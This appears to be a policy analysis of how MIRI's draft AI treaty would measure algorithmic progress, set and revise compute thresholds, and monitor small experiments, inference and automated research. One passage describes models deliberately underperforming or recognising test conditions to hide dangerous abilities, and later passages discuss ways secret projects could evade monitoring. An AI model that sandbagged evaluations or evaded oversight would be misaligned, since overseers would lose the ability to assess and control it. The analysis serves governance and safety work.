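The technical body could partly guard against this by repeating its comparisons at several sizes. Suppose new code and data triple efficiency at 10^22 FLOP and raise it fivefold at 10^23. If the advantage keeps growing at the same rate, it will be about eightfold at 10^24. Declared runs near the ban threshold would show whether this prediction was correct. The same trend would give a factor of 23 at 10^26 FLOP, but nobody could legally check that, and the advantage might stop growing well below that size.

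Results from the band should therefore be a fairly good guide to other runs in the band, but a poor guide to runs far above it. That is enough to judge what legal developers can do. A government would learn much less about what a rival could achieve with a secret run of 10^26 FLOP, and it might underestimate the danger if the rival used a method that looks ordinary at 10^23 FLOP.

### Learning from older models

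Distillation means training a model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took about 3% of the computation. Because the official count omits the larger model's training, A appears to jump even if nobody has improved a training method.

Models older than the treaty would remain in use, so developers would have plenty of models to distil from. To measure the effect of distillation, staff could add a fifth run to the retraining experiment, with new code and new data but no text written by other models. If the gain fell from ninefold to threefold, distillation would explain most of it. Developers would have to record which text came from a model, because software cannot reliably recognise it afterwards.

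Distillation is still a problem when it explains a gain, since the smaller run really does produce the more capable model. But Epoch AI notes that copying a larger model, or "teacher", only lets developers reproduce its abilities with fewer resources and doesn't give them access to higher ones. After a ban, the teachers would stop getting better. This is a reason to think that the 16-fold to 60-fold rates, which come from years when stronger teachers kept appearing, would not continue under a treaty. It is not decisive, because some of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast progress.

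### When scores mislead

Test questions often end up on the web and then in training data. A model may memorise the answers and so score higher than its ability warrants. Later models have had more chance to memorise them, which makes progress look faster than it is. Developers can also train models for well-known tests without copying any questions. In the discussion of MIRI's full post, one reader gave this as a reason to think the estimate is too high.

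Unlike outside testers, who rarely see the training data, the technical body could search it for its own test questions before trusting a score. A search for exact wording would miss translations and paraphrases, so the body should also write new questions regularly and compare scores on the old and new ones. If a model scored 80% on old questions and 55% on new ones of equal difficulty, the old result would be nearly useless. The new questions must stay secret, which is a reason to run the tests at the body's own facilities instead of on a developer's cluster.

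Better elicitation can also be mistaken for better training. Improved prompts, or tools such as a web browser, can raise an old model's score without any further training. Suppose a model from the treaty's first year scored 40% and a new model trained with the same computation scores 60%. If the old model scores 52% with the new prompts and tools, only 8 of the 20 points come from better training. Scher and colleagues want the body to watch for such improvements, so it should keep old models and test them again whenever its elicitation techniques change.

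Models that reason at length can score higher by using more computation on each question, even if their training is no better. Testers could set a fixed limit on computation per question to measure training efficiency, then remove the limit to measure the model's best performance, which matters more for judging danger.

A model could also perform worse in a test than elsewhere. A developer who expected a high score to lead to a pause might train the model to fail questions on subjects such as computer security, or the model might learn to recognise test conditions without anyone intending it. Low scores are therefore weaker evidence than high ones. The body could look for suspicious examples in the training data. It could also train a copy of the model briefly on similar questions. If the score rose sharply after very little training, the model probably had the ability already. These checks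 would not catch every case, and a model that could consistently hide its abilities would defeat most of the measurements in Article XIII.

Measuring how well a model predicts ordinary text would be a useful second check, because deliberately failing a few kinds of question would barely affect the score. But the score is a poor measure of any specific danger, and scores can be compared only if every model predicts the same text.

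### The effect of the whitelist

The whitelist removes much of what the body most wants to measure. If inspectors enforce it, almost everything in the third year's code, and almost every method used to select or generate data, will have been on the list in the first year. The retraining experiment would then show little gain from code, whatever researchers had discovered elsewhere.

Slow growth in A would have at least two explanations. Research might have stopped, or it might have continued among people who kept its results out of declared runs. Tests of declared models cannot show which explanation is correct. They can show how much progress developers make within the treaty's limits, through permitted methods, better settings and new text. Scher and colleagues' modest hopes for monitoring therefore seem about right.

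An unexpected gain in efficiency would be more informative than no change. If the new code tripled efficiency even though the listed methods had not changed, staff would know that they had missed a method or that a combination of permitted methods was more powerful than anyone had realised. They could then look for the cause by restoring the old code piece by piece until the gain disappeared.

The body might learn even more from rejected applications, because a developer who asks to use an unlisted method may explain what it is supposed to achieve. The body could record these requests and count those in which the developer claimed large savings. The draft also requires each government to set up a secure way for researchers to report accidental discoveries, and these reports would reach the body's Research Controls division. However, staff would have to try a new method to find out whether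 it worked, and a successful experiment would create the knowledge that the treaty is supposed to suppress. They could limit these trials to small runs in a secure facility, but a method whose advantage appears only at 10^23 FLOP would then look harmless.

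## How findings would change the thresholds

Suppose that two years after the treaty takes effect, staff of the technical body test a model trained with 10^23 FLOP and find that it does as well as first-year models trained with 10^24. They repeat the training, rule out leaked test questions and conclude that efficiency has risen tenfold. A run at the ban threshold can now produce what would have taken 10^25 FLOP in the first year. To restore the original limit, the body would have to divide the threshold by the gain:

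new threshold = old threshold ÷ gain in efficiency

This gives a ban threshold of 10^23 FLOP and, by the same reasoning, a reporting threshold of 10^21 FLOP. The MIRI draft contains no such formula. In Article XIII, Scher and colleagues say only that test results will inform revisions to the limits on training and chip clusters, to chip monitoring and to research restrictions. Articles III and XIV determine who can make those revisions.

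### The routine route and the emergency route

Normally the Director-General would propose a change on behalf of the technical body, and either member of the Executive Council, the United States or China, could veto it. It is unclear whether the change would take effect if neither responds. Under Article III the body proposes changes, but under Article XIV it makes them, subject to the veto. In MIRI's summary, the body updates the thresholds when needed, which fits the second reading. The draft sets no deadline for a veto.

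If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can act alone and issue an emergency order that immediately changes the training thresholds, the size at which owners must declare a cluster, or the boundaries of restricted research. The order lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and each member again has a veto. *Article III*, an earlier version on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also sets a thirty-day limit and requires the Council's approval, but doesn't mention individual vetoes in this clause.

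If silence counts as consent to routine changes, an emergency cut has a stricter requirement than a routine one, because two governments must agree to it within a month. A government that was distracted by an election, or wanted a concession on tariffs, could end the emergency cut by doing nothing. The Director-General could reduce this risk by submitting the same change as a routine proposal on the first day. The draft doesn't prohibit renewing an expired order, but a government that objected could presumably veto each new one.

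Thirty days is long enough to check some findings. With 1,000 H100s, staff could repeat several runs of 10^22 FLOP within days and confirm that a new method had tripled efficiency. They could not complete a trial to test whether a model helps novices make a weapon in that time, and the governments would also need time to negotiate. Six months would be more realistic, though governments may not want an international official to have the power to stop legal projects for that long.

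Changes to the purposes of the articles or to the governance structure are amendments, which require the Council's consensus. Other states receive an explanation and can send recommendations, which the Council may ignore. A state like Canada could leave the treaty over an amendment, but it would have to give twelve months' notice and then surrender or disable its covered chip clusters.

All parties would meet at a review conference every three years, though Scher and colleagues concede that this interval may need to be shorter. If efficiency tripled each year, it would rise 27-fold between conferences. If it rose more than about 4.6-fold a year, the compute needed to train a given ability could fall through the whole monitored band, from the ban threshold to the reporting threshold, between conferences. The technical body can propose changes between conferences, so the conference would mainly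 let the other states raise complaints.

### When the two governments disagree

If the Council cannot agree on an emergency cut, the old threshold returns on the thirty-first day. Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as a protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. But the rule makes tightening just as hard, and a fixed threshold becomes looser in effect as training methods improve, so a government that wants looser limits only has to refuse every change. If methods become three times as efficient each year, keeping the ban at 10^24 FLOP for two years has roughly the same effect as raising it to 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have had with no progress.

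However, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each run in the monitored band, which limits the damage. If China vetoed a ban on runs above 10^23 FLOP, American inspectors could still refuse every new run above that size, including Chinese ones. China could retaliate by refusing American runs. The stricter government would therefore set the ban in practice, whatever the official threshold.

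This informal ban would not stop runs already under way, because inspectors cannot withdraw their approval, and it would not affect runs below the reporting threshold. Deadlock is therefore most harmful when the reporting threshold needs to fall. Adding members to the Council would make deadlock more likely, so the drafters want changes to require agreement from only a few governments.

In Miotti's 2023 treaty, all member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. The articles on these meetings contain no voting rule and give nobody the power to change a threshold between meetings. States would later negotiate an international agency, which would then take over adjusting the thresholds.

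A yearly review is three times as frequent as MIRI's conferences and gives smaller states a part in the discussion, but it would be too slow to respond to a sudden discovery. For emergencies, Miotti's treaty requires each state to prepare and test plans, for instance to stop a run as it crosses the upper threshold or to cut off access to a dangerous model. Each state may also adopt stricter limits at home without other states' approval, which avoids deadlock but doesn't restrict training abroad.

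### How much warning the monitored band gives

The gap between the thresholds gives the technical body time to notice that smaller runs are catching up. Suppose efficiency grows by a factor g each year, so that it has grown by g^t after t years. A run at the reporting threshold matches what a run at the ban threshold could first achieve when g^t = 100. Solving for t gives:

t = ln(100) ÷ ln(g)

For further training of older models, the two limits differ by a factor of 10 instead of 100, so the time is exactly half as long. The rates below are the drafters' assumption, the estimate from combined test scores, and the two ends of the range in MIRI's analysis of catching up.

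| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Warning for new models | Warning for post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 7 months |

If the compute needed for an ability started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold a year, it would be about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two, 3.7 × 10^22 after three and 1.2 × 10^22 after four. Staff could track the ability down through the band in four yearly rounds of tests. If the compute needed fell sixtyfold a year, it would be 1.7 × 10^22 after one year, and staff might see the ability only once.

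If staff needed six months to establish a trend and the governments needed another six to agree on a response, 3.2 years of warning time would remain at the threefold rate but only about six weeks at the sixtyfold rate. For post-training, the warning time at either of MIRI's rates would end before the governments agreed. The older models are often stronger than anything a developer could legally train from scratch, so the shorter warning time applies where unreported work could start from the most capable models. The post-training figures are also the least certain.

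The calculation starts when an ability first appears in a legal run, so it gives warning of unreported runs but not of the first dangerous model, which somebody would already have trained. Testing older models that took more computation would help. If the computation needed for an ability falls threefold a year, an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP would come within the ban threshold in 2.1 years. Tests of the largest old models would therefore show what legal runs will soon be able to do, except for abilities that no existing model has.

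At a given growth rate, the length of the warning depends only on the ratio between the thresholds. Miotti's thresholds are a thousand times apart, which would give 6.3 years of warning at threefold annual growth and 2.5 years at sixteenfold. But national regulators would have to notice the trend and tell each other. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan have the same hundredfold gap between thresholds as MIRI's plan, so they would give the same warning time.

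### Why the warning could be longer or shorter

All these rates come from years in which researchers could work freely and share their results. If the treaty's restrictions slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, the warning for new models would last more than eleven years. The historical rates are also disputed. In the discussion of MIRI's analysis, one reader thought it plausible, or slightly high, that the cost of reaching a test score falls 16- to 26-fold a year, but thought this rate overstated how fast developers catch up.

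Ho and colleagues, in their work on a common scale for AI tests, also estimated efficiency gains within particular families of models. For Meta's Llama 2 models, they estimated a fourfold gain a year, with a 95% confidence interval from one to ten. A tenfold gain would give two years of warning, while a factor of one would mean no progress, so an ability would never reach the reporting threshold. They add that efficiency may grow faster for runs of 10^25 FLOP than for runs of 10^21, but they didn't have enough data to test this. If it grew threefold a year down to 10^23 FLOP and only twofold below that, the warning would be 5.4 years, instead of 4.2 with threefold growth throughout.

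A single discovery could shorten the warning much more than an error in the average rate of progress would. The drafters use an estimate that the transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain. Another method that valuable would immediately shrink a hundredfold gap to about fourteenfold. If progress then continued at threefold a year, 2.4 years of warning would remain for new models. For post-training, only about four months would remain. Gundlach and colleagues tentatively estimate that the transformer's gain was 352-fold, and a sudden gain that large would leave no warning.

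Limits on training might make such discoveries rarer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small experiments by a team at the University of Chicago, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. If so, a researcher restricted to small runs would be less likely to make the next one. This is only modestly reassuring, because an amount of computation that was large at the time may be small now. The largest model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train, less than a four-hundredth of MIRI's reporting threshold. Under the treaty, anyone could run an experiment of that size without telling the technical body, although the research might be illegal.

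### Why the thresholds cannot keep falling

If algorithmic efficiency rose threefold a year, keeping the original level of protection would require cutting both thresholds tenfold about every two years. The first cut would lower the reporting threshold to 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in twelve days. The technical body would then need reports from university groups and small companies that had never owned a cluster.

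The limit on undeclared clusters would sooner become too low to cut further. To keep up with threefold annual progress, it would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a single chip after two and a half years. With sixteenfold annual progress, it would have to fall to a single chip after one year. The cut to 8 H100s mentioned in the draft would offset less than eight months of threefold progress.

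Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the size at which a policy stops working. As the size needed for a violation falls, more people can commit one and there are more places to search. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and at least 10,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Secret chip factories would also become more feasible if a violation needed fewer or simpler chips, but they would still be easier to find than the data centres.

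The technical body could leave the reporting threshold at 10^22 FLOP and lower only the ban threshold. This would be easier to enforce but would narrow the monitored band. With the ban at 10^23 FLOP, the warning time would halve to 2.1 years at threefold annual growth. A second tenfold cut would eliminate the band, leaving no monitored legal runs to learn from. For post-training, the first tenfold cut would eliminate it. Each cut to the ban threshold would therefore remove some of the information that would justify the next one.

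Higher thresholds can be lowered further. *A Narrow Path* could lower its regulatory threshold a thousandfold, from 10^25 FLOP to MIRI's 10^22, which would take more than six years if the threshold fell threefold each year. But developers could legally train much larger models in the meantime.

Cuts to the thresholds can only be a temporary answer, so a treaty meant to last decades depends on slowing algorithmic progress. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work. Scher and colleagues expect that, if the bans fail, leaders may eventually have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

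### Responses other than a lower threshold

A threshold applies to every project of a given size, whatever the cause of the problem. Several other measures in the MIRI draft are more precise or last longer.

| Response | When it takes effect | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to a threshold | At once | After 30 days, unless the Council approves it |
| Pause on a run or class of runs | At once | When the body considers the runs safe, or a Council member vetoes the pause |
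| Removal of a method from the whitelist | Through the routine procedure | When the body restores the method |
| New definition of restricted research | At once in an emergency, otherwise through the routine procedure | After 30 days if it was an emergency change without approval |
| Switching off chips | When the body cannot verify their use | When it can |

A pause on a class of runs is probably the best immediate response. It has no thirty-day limit, so a government that disliked it would have to veto it openly. The technical body could even define the class as all runs above 10^23 FLOP, which would amount to a ban at a lower threshold with no expiry date. Governments would probably see that as an abuse if it lasted long, and the Council should decide in advance whether to allow it.

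If experiments trace a gain to one method, the body could remove that method from the whitelist and let other projects continue at the same size. But removal would affect only runs above the reporting threshold. To stop people from developing the method in smaller runs, the Research Controls division would have to redefine restricted research. It could prohibit the work or classify it as controlled, which would require governments to monitor it and make it available to the division. A public definition would have to describe the method well enough for researchers to avoid it, so people running a secret project would also learn from it what to try.

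Lowering the cluster limit is a poor emergency measure. States have 120 days to find and move their covered clusters when the treaty begins, so an emergency order that lowered the limit to 8 H100s would probably lapse before most owners could comply. The body could act faster by restricting the connections, speed or numerical precision of chips in declared facilities, but this would not affect undeclared chips.

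### When the limits might rise

Testing could also show that the limits were too strict. Suppose that after five years, models trained just below 10^24 FLOP still seemed harmless and efficiency had barely changed. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to adjust the thresholds "however merited", so it could propose raising the ban threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The proposal would have to go through the routine procedure, because keeping an overly strict limit is not a security emergency, and either government could veto it.

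The technical body could proceed more cautiously by using the exceptions for particular activities. It could authorise a few medical models at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, supervise them closely and test the results before anyone changed the general limit. This would give the two governments evidence about larger runs that they couldn't get from the monitored band.

Lifting all the restrictions would require much more. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions including a research field that has spent years successfully solving problems in giving AI the right goals, and an established consensus that its methods would work for superintelligence. They also mention strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Tests of medium-sized models could contribute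 to the safety research, but good results from those tests would not satisfy these conditions.

Under Miotti's treaty, the future agency could lift the moratorium if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The agency would also research how to control such systems, so it would be judging its own work. After years of research, its staff might be too ready to conclude that they had succeeded.

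MIRI's technical body would have the opposite bias. Its staff would look for dangerous abilities, and everyone would blame them for missing one. If a limit was unnecessary, nobody would know which useful models it had stopped developers from training. Scher and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they warn that "overzealous actors" could impose misguided restrictions with little or no benefit. They propose careful review and a veto for each Council member, which could block an unjustified cut to a threshold but could not make the staff propose an increase.

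The Council could require the body to specify in advance which results would justify raising a threshold, and to estimate each year what is lost when the existing limits cause projects to be abandoned or refused. It could also have outside experts argue for an increase at each review. The case for caution is strong if a mistake could cause human extinction, but it would support almost any lowering of the thresholds, however small the benefit, unless somebody also had to account for the losses.

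## What monitored runs do not show

The technical body's decisions about thresholds would rest mainly on tests of models from declared training. But AI can improve in ways that barely show up in reports on medium-sized runs. Researchers can discover better training methods in experiments too small to report. People can get better results from an existing model by using more computation each time they run it. Existing models can also do some of the research.

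### Experiments below the reporting threshold

The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves undeclared has 16 H100s. It takes about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so it could complete about 50 runs a year just under the threshold, for a total of about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Someone who only wanted to compare training methods could use much smaller runs, and the cluster could complete about 5,000 of these a year at 10^20 FLOP each.

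Nobody would have to report these runs, even though much of this research would be illegal under Article VIII, which restricts work on more efficient training whatever the size of the experiment.

Past research gives some idea of what people could discover at this scale. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in the initial training of Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their three predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, estimated the total computation used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. Where the paper described the hardware, Barnett also calculated the hardware's speed.

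Barnett estimates that the training for "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper on the transformer, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including trial versions trained to see which parts of the design mattered. The training ran on one machine with eight chips. Sixteen H100s could repeat all of it in about 42 minutes. The table gives a few more of Barnett's estimates, with hardware speed converted into H100-equivalents.

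| Innovation | Year | Total computation (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| ZeRO, which saves memory when many chips train one model | 2019 | Negligible | 51 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do part of the transformer's arithmetic | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
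| FP8-LM, training with 8-bit numbers | 2023 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 16 |
| Multi-token prediction, training a model to guess several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | Not stated |

On these estimates, 24 of the 36 innovations took less than 10^22 FLOP in total, and none took as much as 10^24. Nine used a negligible amount, mostly because they were more efficient ways to do the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Of the 23 innovations whose papers gave enough information about hardware, 15 used no more than 16 H100-equivalents. Most of the other eight help large numbers of chips work together, which is hard to test on a few. Under the treaty, researchers would need a declared facility for that work, but they wouldn't have to report runs below the threshold.

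The totals also understate how much research could go unreported, because they cover whole projects and the treaty's threshold applies to single runs. DeepMind's 2022 work on dividing computation between model size and data took about 10^23 FLOP by Barnett's estimate, but the team spread its experiments over more than 400 models, an average of about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP each. If inspectors knew about such a series, they might count it as one large search for the best settings, which the draft treats as a training run.

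Barnett concludes that limits on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Even capping computation at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at 8 H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

More recent innovations look less suited to small clusters. Among those that needed a meaningful amount of computation, the total per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), much faster than chips became cheaper. Only 3 of the 22 innovations up to the end of 2022 took more than 10^22 FLOP, compared with 7 of the 8 from 2024. If the trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP.

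Researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to limit their computation, so the amount they used is a poor guide to the amount they needed. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small models. But published papers leave out most failed experiments, and proving that a method works at scale can take far more computation than the first paper used. The study also leaves out post-training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

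The count also does not measure how useful each innovation was. The University of Chicago research that Epoch AI described found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation. That is compatible with Barnett's result if small experiments mostly produce small gains, although the transformer is an exception. A governing body should therefore expect steady unreported progress and an occasional much larger advance.

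One remedy would be to limit the total computation that each person or company may use in a given period, so that officials could count small experiments together. Barnett gives the example of 10^21 FLOP a month, which 16 H100s would use up in less than 18 hours. But enforcing the limit would require installing counters on the chips or moving the work to supervised cloud services, which would extend monitoring to the small owners whom MIRI wants to leave alone.

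### More computation at the time of use

Inference means running a finished model. Besides letting a model reason for longer, users can spend extra computation on having it make many attempts and keeping the best one. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a programming problem, and a computer can reliably check each solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

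1 − (1 − 0.01)^k

This gives 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. A test that allowed one attempt would make the model look almost useless at a task that a user could nearly always get it to complete within 500 attempts.

Running a finished model does not count as training. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the Canadian hospital model, with 29 billion parameters, needs about 5.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token. After about 170 billion tokens, it would have used 10^22 FLOP, as much as a training run at the reporting threshold. The company would not have to report this under Article IV, whatever the tokens were used for. Inspectors at the data centre might see that the chips were running a finished model, but that is legal.

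The MIRI draft is unclear about whether it restricts research into better ways to use models. Its commentary says that the research ban would need to cover algorithms for inference, but the four kinds of restricted research in Article VIII all concern training methods or chips. Scher and colleagues worry that a major invention could make much better use of inference, which could improve even models older than the treaty without any new training.

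Cost limits the danger somewhat, because someone has to pay for extra inference each time, whereas better training improves every later answer. A hospital would not buy 500 attempts at an ordinary letter, but a government looking for a weakness in an enemy's computer network might buy millions. The technical body could plan for such heavy use by testing old and new models with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts and recording how quickly their scores rise. Even so, a rich user could spend more on one problem than the staff spent on the whole test.

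### When existing models do the research

In their notes on chip monitoring, Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs "don't obviously seem capable enough" for their use to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. This assumption made the treaty easier to design, because checking whether somebody is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't being used for dangerous research.

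By late 2026 the assumption looks much weaker. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised that work. In *Research acceleration*, published that month, OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

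Both companies measured their own systems, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Companies that sell AI have an interest in impressive figures, but some of the less flattering evidence also comes from them. Anthropic's September system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

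These findings can all be true. Suppose that Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days would take 74, so research would be only about 1.35 times as fast:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

To double the pace in this way, AI would have to eliminate half the work. The calculation is crude, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and some of the work it leads may be work nobody would otherwise have done. Still, AI can do a large share of the work without speeding projects up much, particularly if they mostly wait for experiments to finish.

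Fist, Khan and colleagues, writing from outside the companies, take a similar view in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They think the evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much this will accelerate AI capabilities or create severe risks. They want governments and the public to have more information about it.

If existing models can substantially automate AI development, the drafters think governments would have to control their use as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. Many AI companies already monitor use, for instance to stop customers from designing biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive that monitoring is. A treaty signed in 2027 that let people keep using the best models of 2026 might need such controls from its first day.

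Automated research would also make small experiments more productive. A person with 16 H100s might struggle to design and interpret thousands of training runs a year, but an AI agent could write the code, start each run and choose the next one. If an openly released model could do this, nobody could recall it, and the owner of an undeclared cluster would need few or no skilled colleagues. Reported runs might reveal a method discovered this way only if a developer later used it at a larger scale.

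### Watching researchers instead of runs

MIRI's main answer to hidden progress is to restrict research by prohibiting some work and putting other work under government monitoring. A national agency in each state would explain the rules to researchers and punish violations.

Article IX lists three ways to check compliance across borders. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted subjects or now work on related ones, and the person's own government could oversee the interview. Officials could also track where these people work. Auditors from the two countries could work inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI research companies.

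These checks are practical mainly because the most important researchers are few. Of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, the drafters think probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. If each government sent one interviewer to every meeting, and a meeting took a working day including preparation, each government would need about 23 interviewers to see all 5,000 people once a year. Each would need more than 300 to see the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences. No government could interview the millions or tens of millions of people with basic technical knowledge of AI.

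Large secret projects would probably leave signs in employment records, such as several well-known researchers taking vague jobs in the same city. Small projects are harder to detect, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might be able to develop an alternative to current AI methods. Automated research would make such projects even harder to detect, because an AI agent has no employment record and nobody can recruit it as a whistleblower.

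The controls would also greatly restrict scientific freedom. States would have to keep people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope to keep the restrictions narrow and allow work on specific applications, but in practice that work would be hard to separate from prohibited research. A university team that halves the cost of training a medical model may have found a method that also works for general-purpose models.

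American law already restricts some private research. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if they have never worked for the government. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing AI research would face the same question and affect far more people.

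Voluntary guidelines and help finding other work are options besides penalties. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. An international centre set up in 1994 found peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists. Similar help for AI researchers who lost their jobs because of the treaty could make them less likely to join a secret project.

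A publication ban would also deprive the technical body of information. Barnett's study was possible because researchers had published their methods and usually enough detail to estimate the computation. If they stopped publishing, the body would have to rely more on interviews, confidential reports and whatever it could learn from how chips were used.

### Accounting for all of a company's computation

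The nine-day run of the Canadian hospital model would occupy the cluster for about 2.5% of the year. The treaty's chip monitoring is meant to confirm that the company did no illegal training during the rest of the year, but it would not necessarily show how much of that time went to small experiments or to AI agents doing research. Two proposals from November 2026 would have companies account for all their computation.

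*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular reports, checked by outside auditors, on how companies divide their computation among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants the leading companies to slow down and proposes these reports as the first step.

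Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how a company would compile one. It would log every job on its chips in a database, with the type of chip, the period and the number of GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by one chip. The other details depend on the kind of job:

| Kind of job | What the log would also contain |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The person responsible, the code and datasets, any jobs or AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
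| Customers' use of models | The customer's access key, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the results feed into training |
| The company's own use of models | The same details, plus any AI research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring for safety or misuse | The person responsible, the model, the number of tokens, and the jobs it monitors |

For work done by models, the company would also keep transcripts unless it had agreed not to retain the data.

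The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimate how much of its capacity was idle. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. Dean and Larsen admit that this category is hard to define. They would count any job that improved capabilities, even if it also improved safety.

Their example shows how a report might look before and after a company moved computation away from making models more capable:

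| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company might publish such a report every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects the company had classified as not advancing capabilities, chosen in proportion to the computation they used. If a wrongly classified project used 10% of that category's computation, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including it. The chance would be only 26% for a project that used 1%, but it would be over 99% across a year of fortnightly samples. The auditor would still have to recognise the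 mistake from the description.

Lifland says the auditor must confirm both that the computation it can see went to the uses the company claims and that there is no other computation. Dean and Larsen say the basic procedure is not reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. The 6% figure is an estimate for a system that nobody has yet tried at full scale.

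Whether 6% is good enough depends on what a government wants to verify. If the figure means 6% of a company's total computation, auditors could easily distinguish a company that spent 66% on making models more capable from one that spent 20%. But a company limited to 15% might be spending 21% without being detected. The MIRI thresholds require far more precision. For a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could reach the ban threshold in under five hours. The reports could therefore supplement the checks on individual training runs but not replace them.

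A company-wide compute log would mainly help a governing body see work that no single run reveals. If small experiments rose from 5% to 25% of a company's computation in a year, staff could ask what the company was trying to discover, even if every experiment was far below 10^22 FLOP. They could also see how much inference went to internal research and how much produced training data. Because the log would link research jobs to the agents that started them, auditors could estimate how much research the company's AI was doing without relying on the company's rating of who "led" it.

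Lifland gives another reason to monitor research as well as training. If governments only delay training runs, researchers can keep improving their methods, and the unused improvements accumulate. Progress may then jump when someone approves a run, or a rival may steal the methods first. MIRI's research restrictions aim to prevent this, and records of how companies use their chips would help inspectors check whether the restrictions work.

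The technical body could use the workload declarations allowed under the MIRI draft to ask operators for each job's purpose and its links to other jobs, as well as evidence that it was not illegal training. The categories for reporting jobs would have to change, since the treaty would prohibit much of the research that companies now do. The technical body would also need to keep the detailed log, because a percentage for "other research" could hide an important discovery that took very little computation. The system would still not cover undeclared clusters of up to 16 H100s.

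The proposals have a more immediate purpose than a treaty of that kind. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a shorter post about the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself) by a year. They think governments should use that year to set up something more durable, and mention MIRI's agreement as one possibility. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) recommends moving from national to international limits as early as feasible. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the American think tank where Fist and Khan work, is more cautious. It would have companies move resources away from risky research only if automation passed a preset threshold, but even that requires some way to know what the companies use their computation for.

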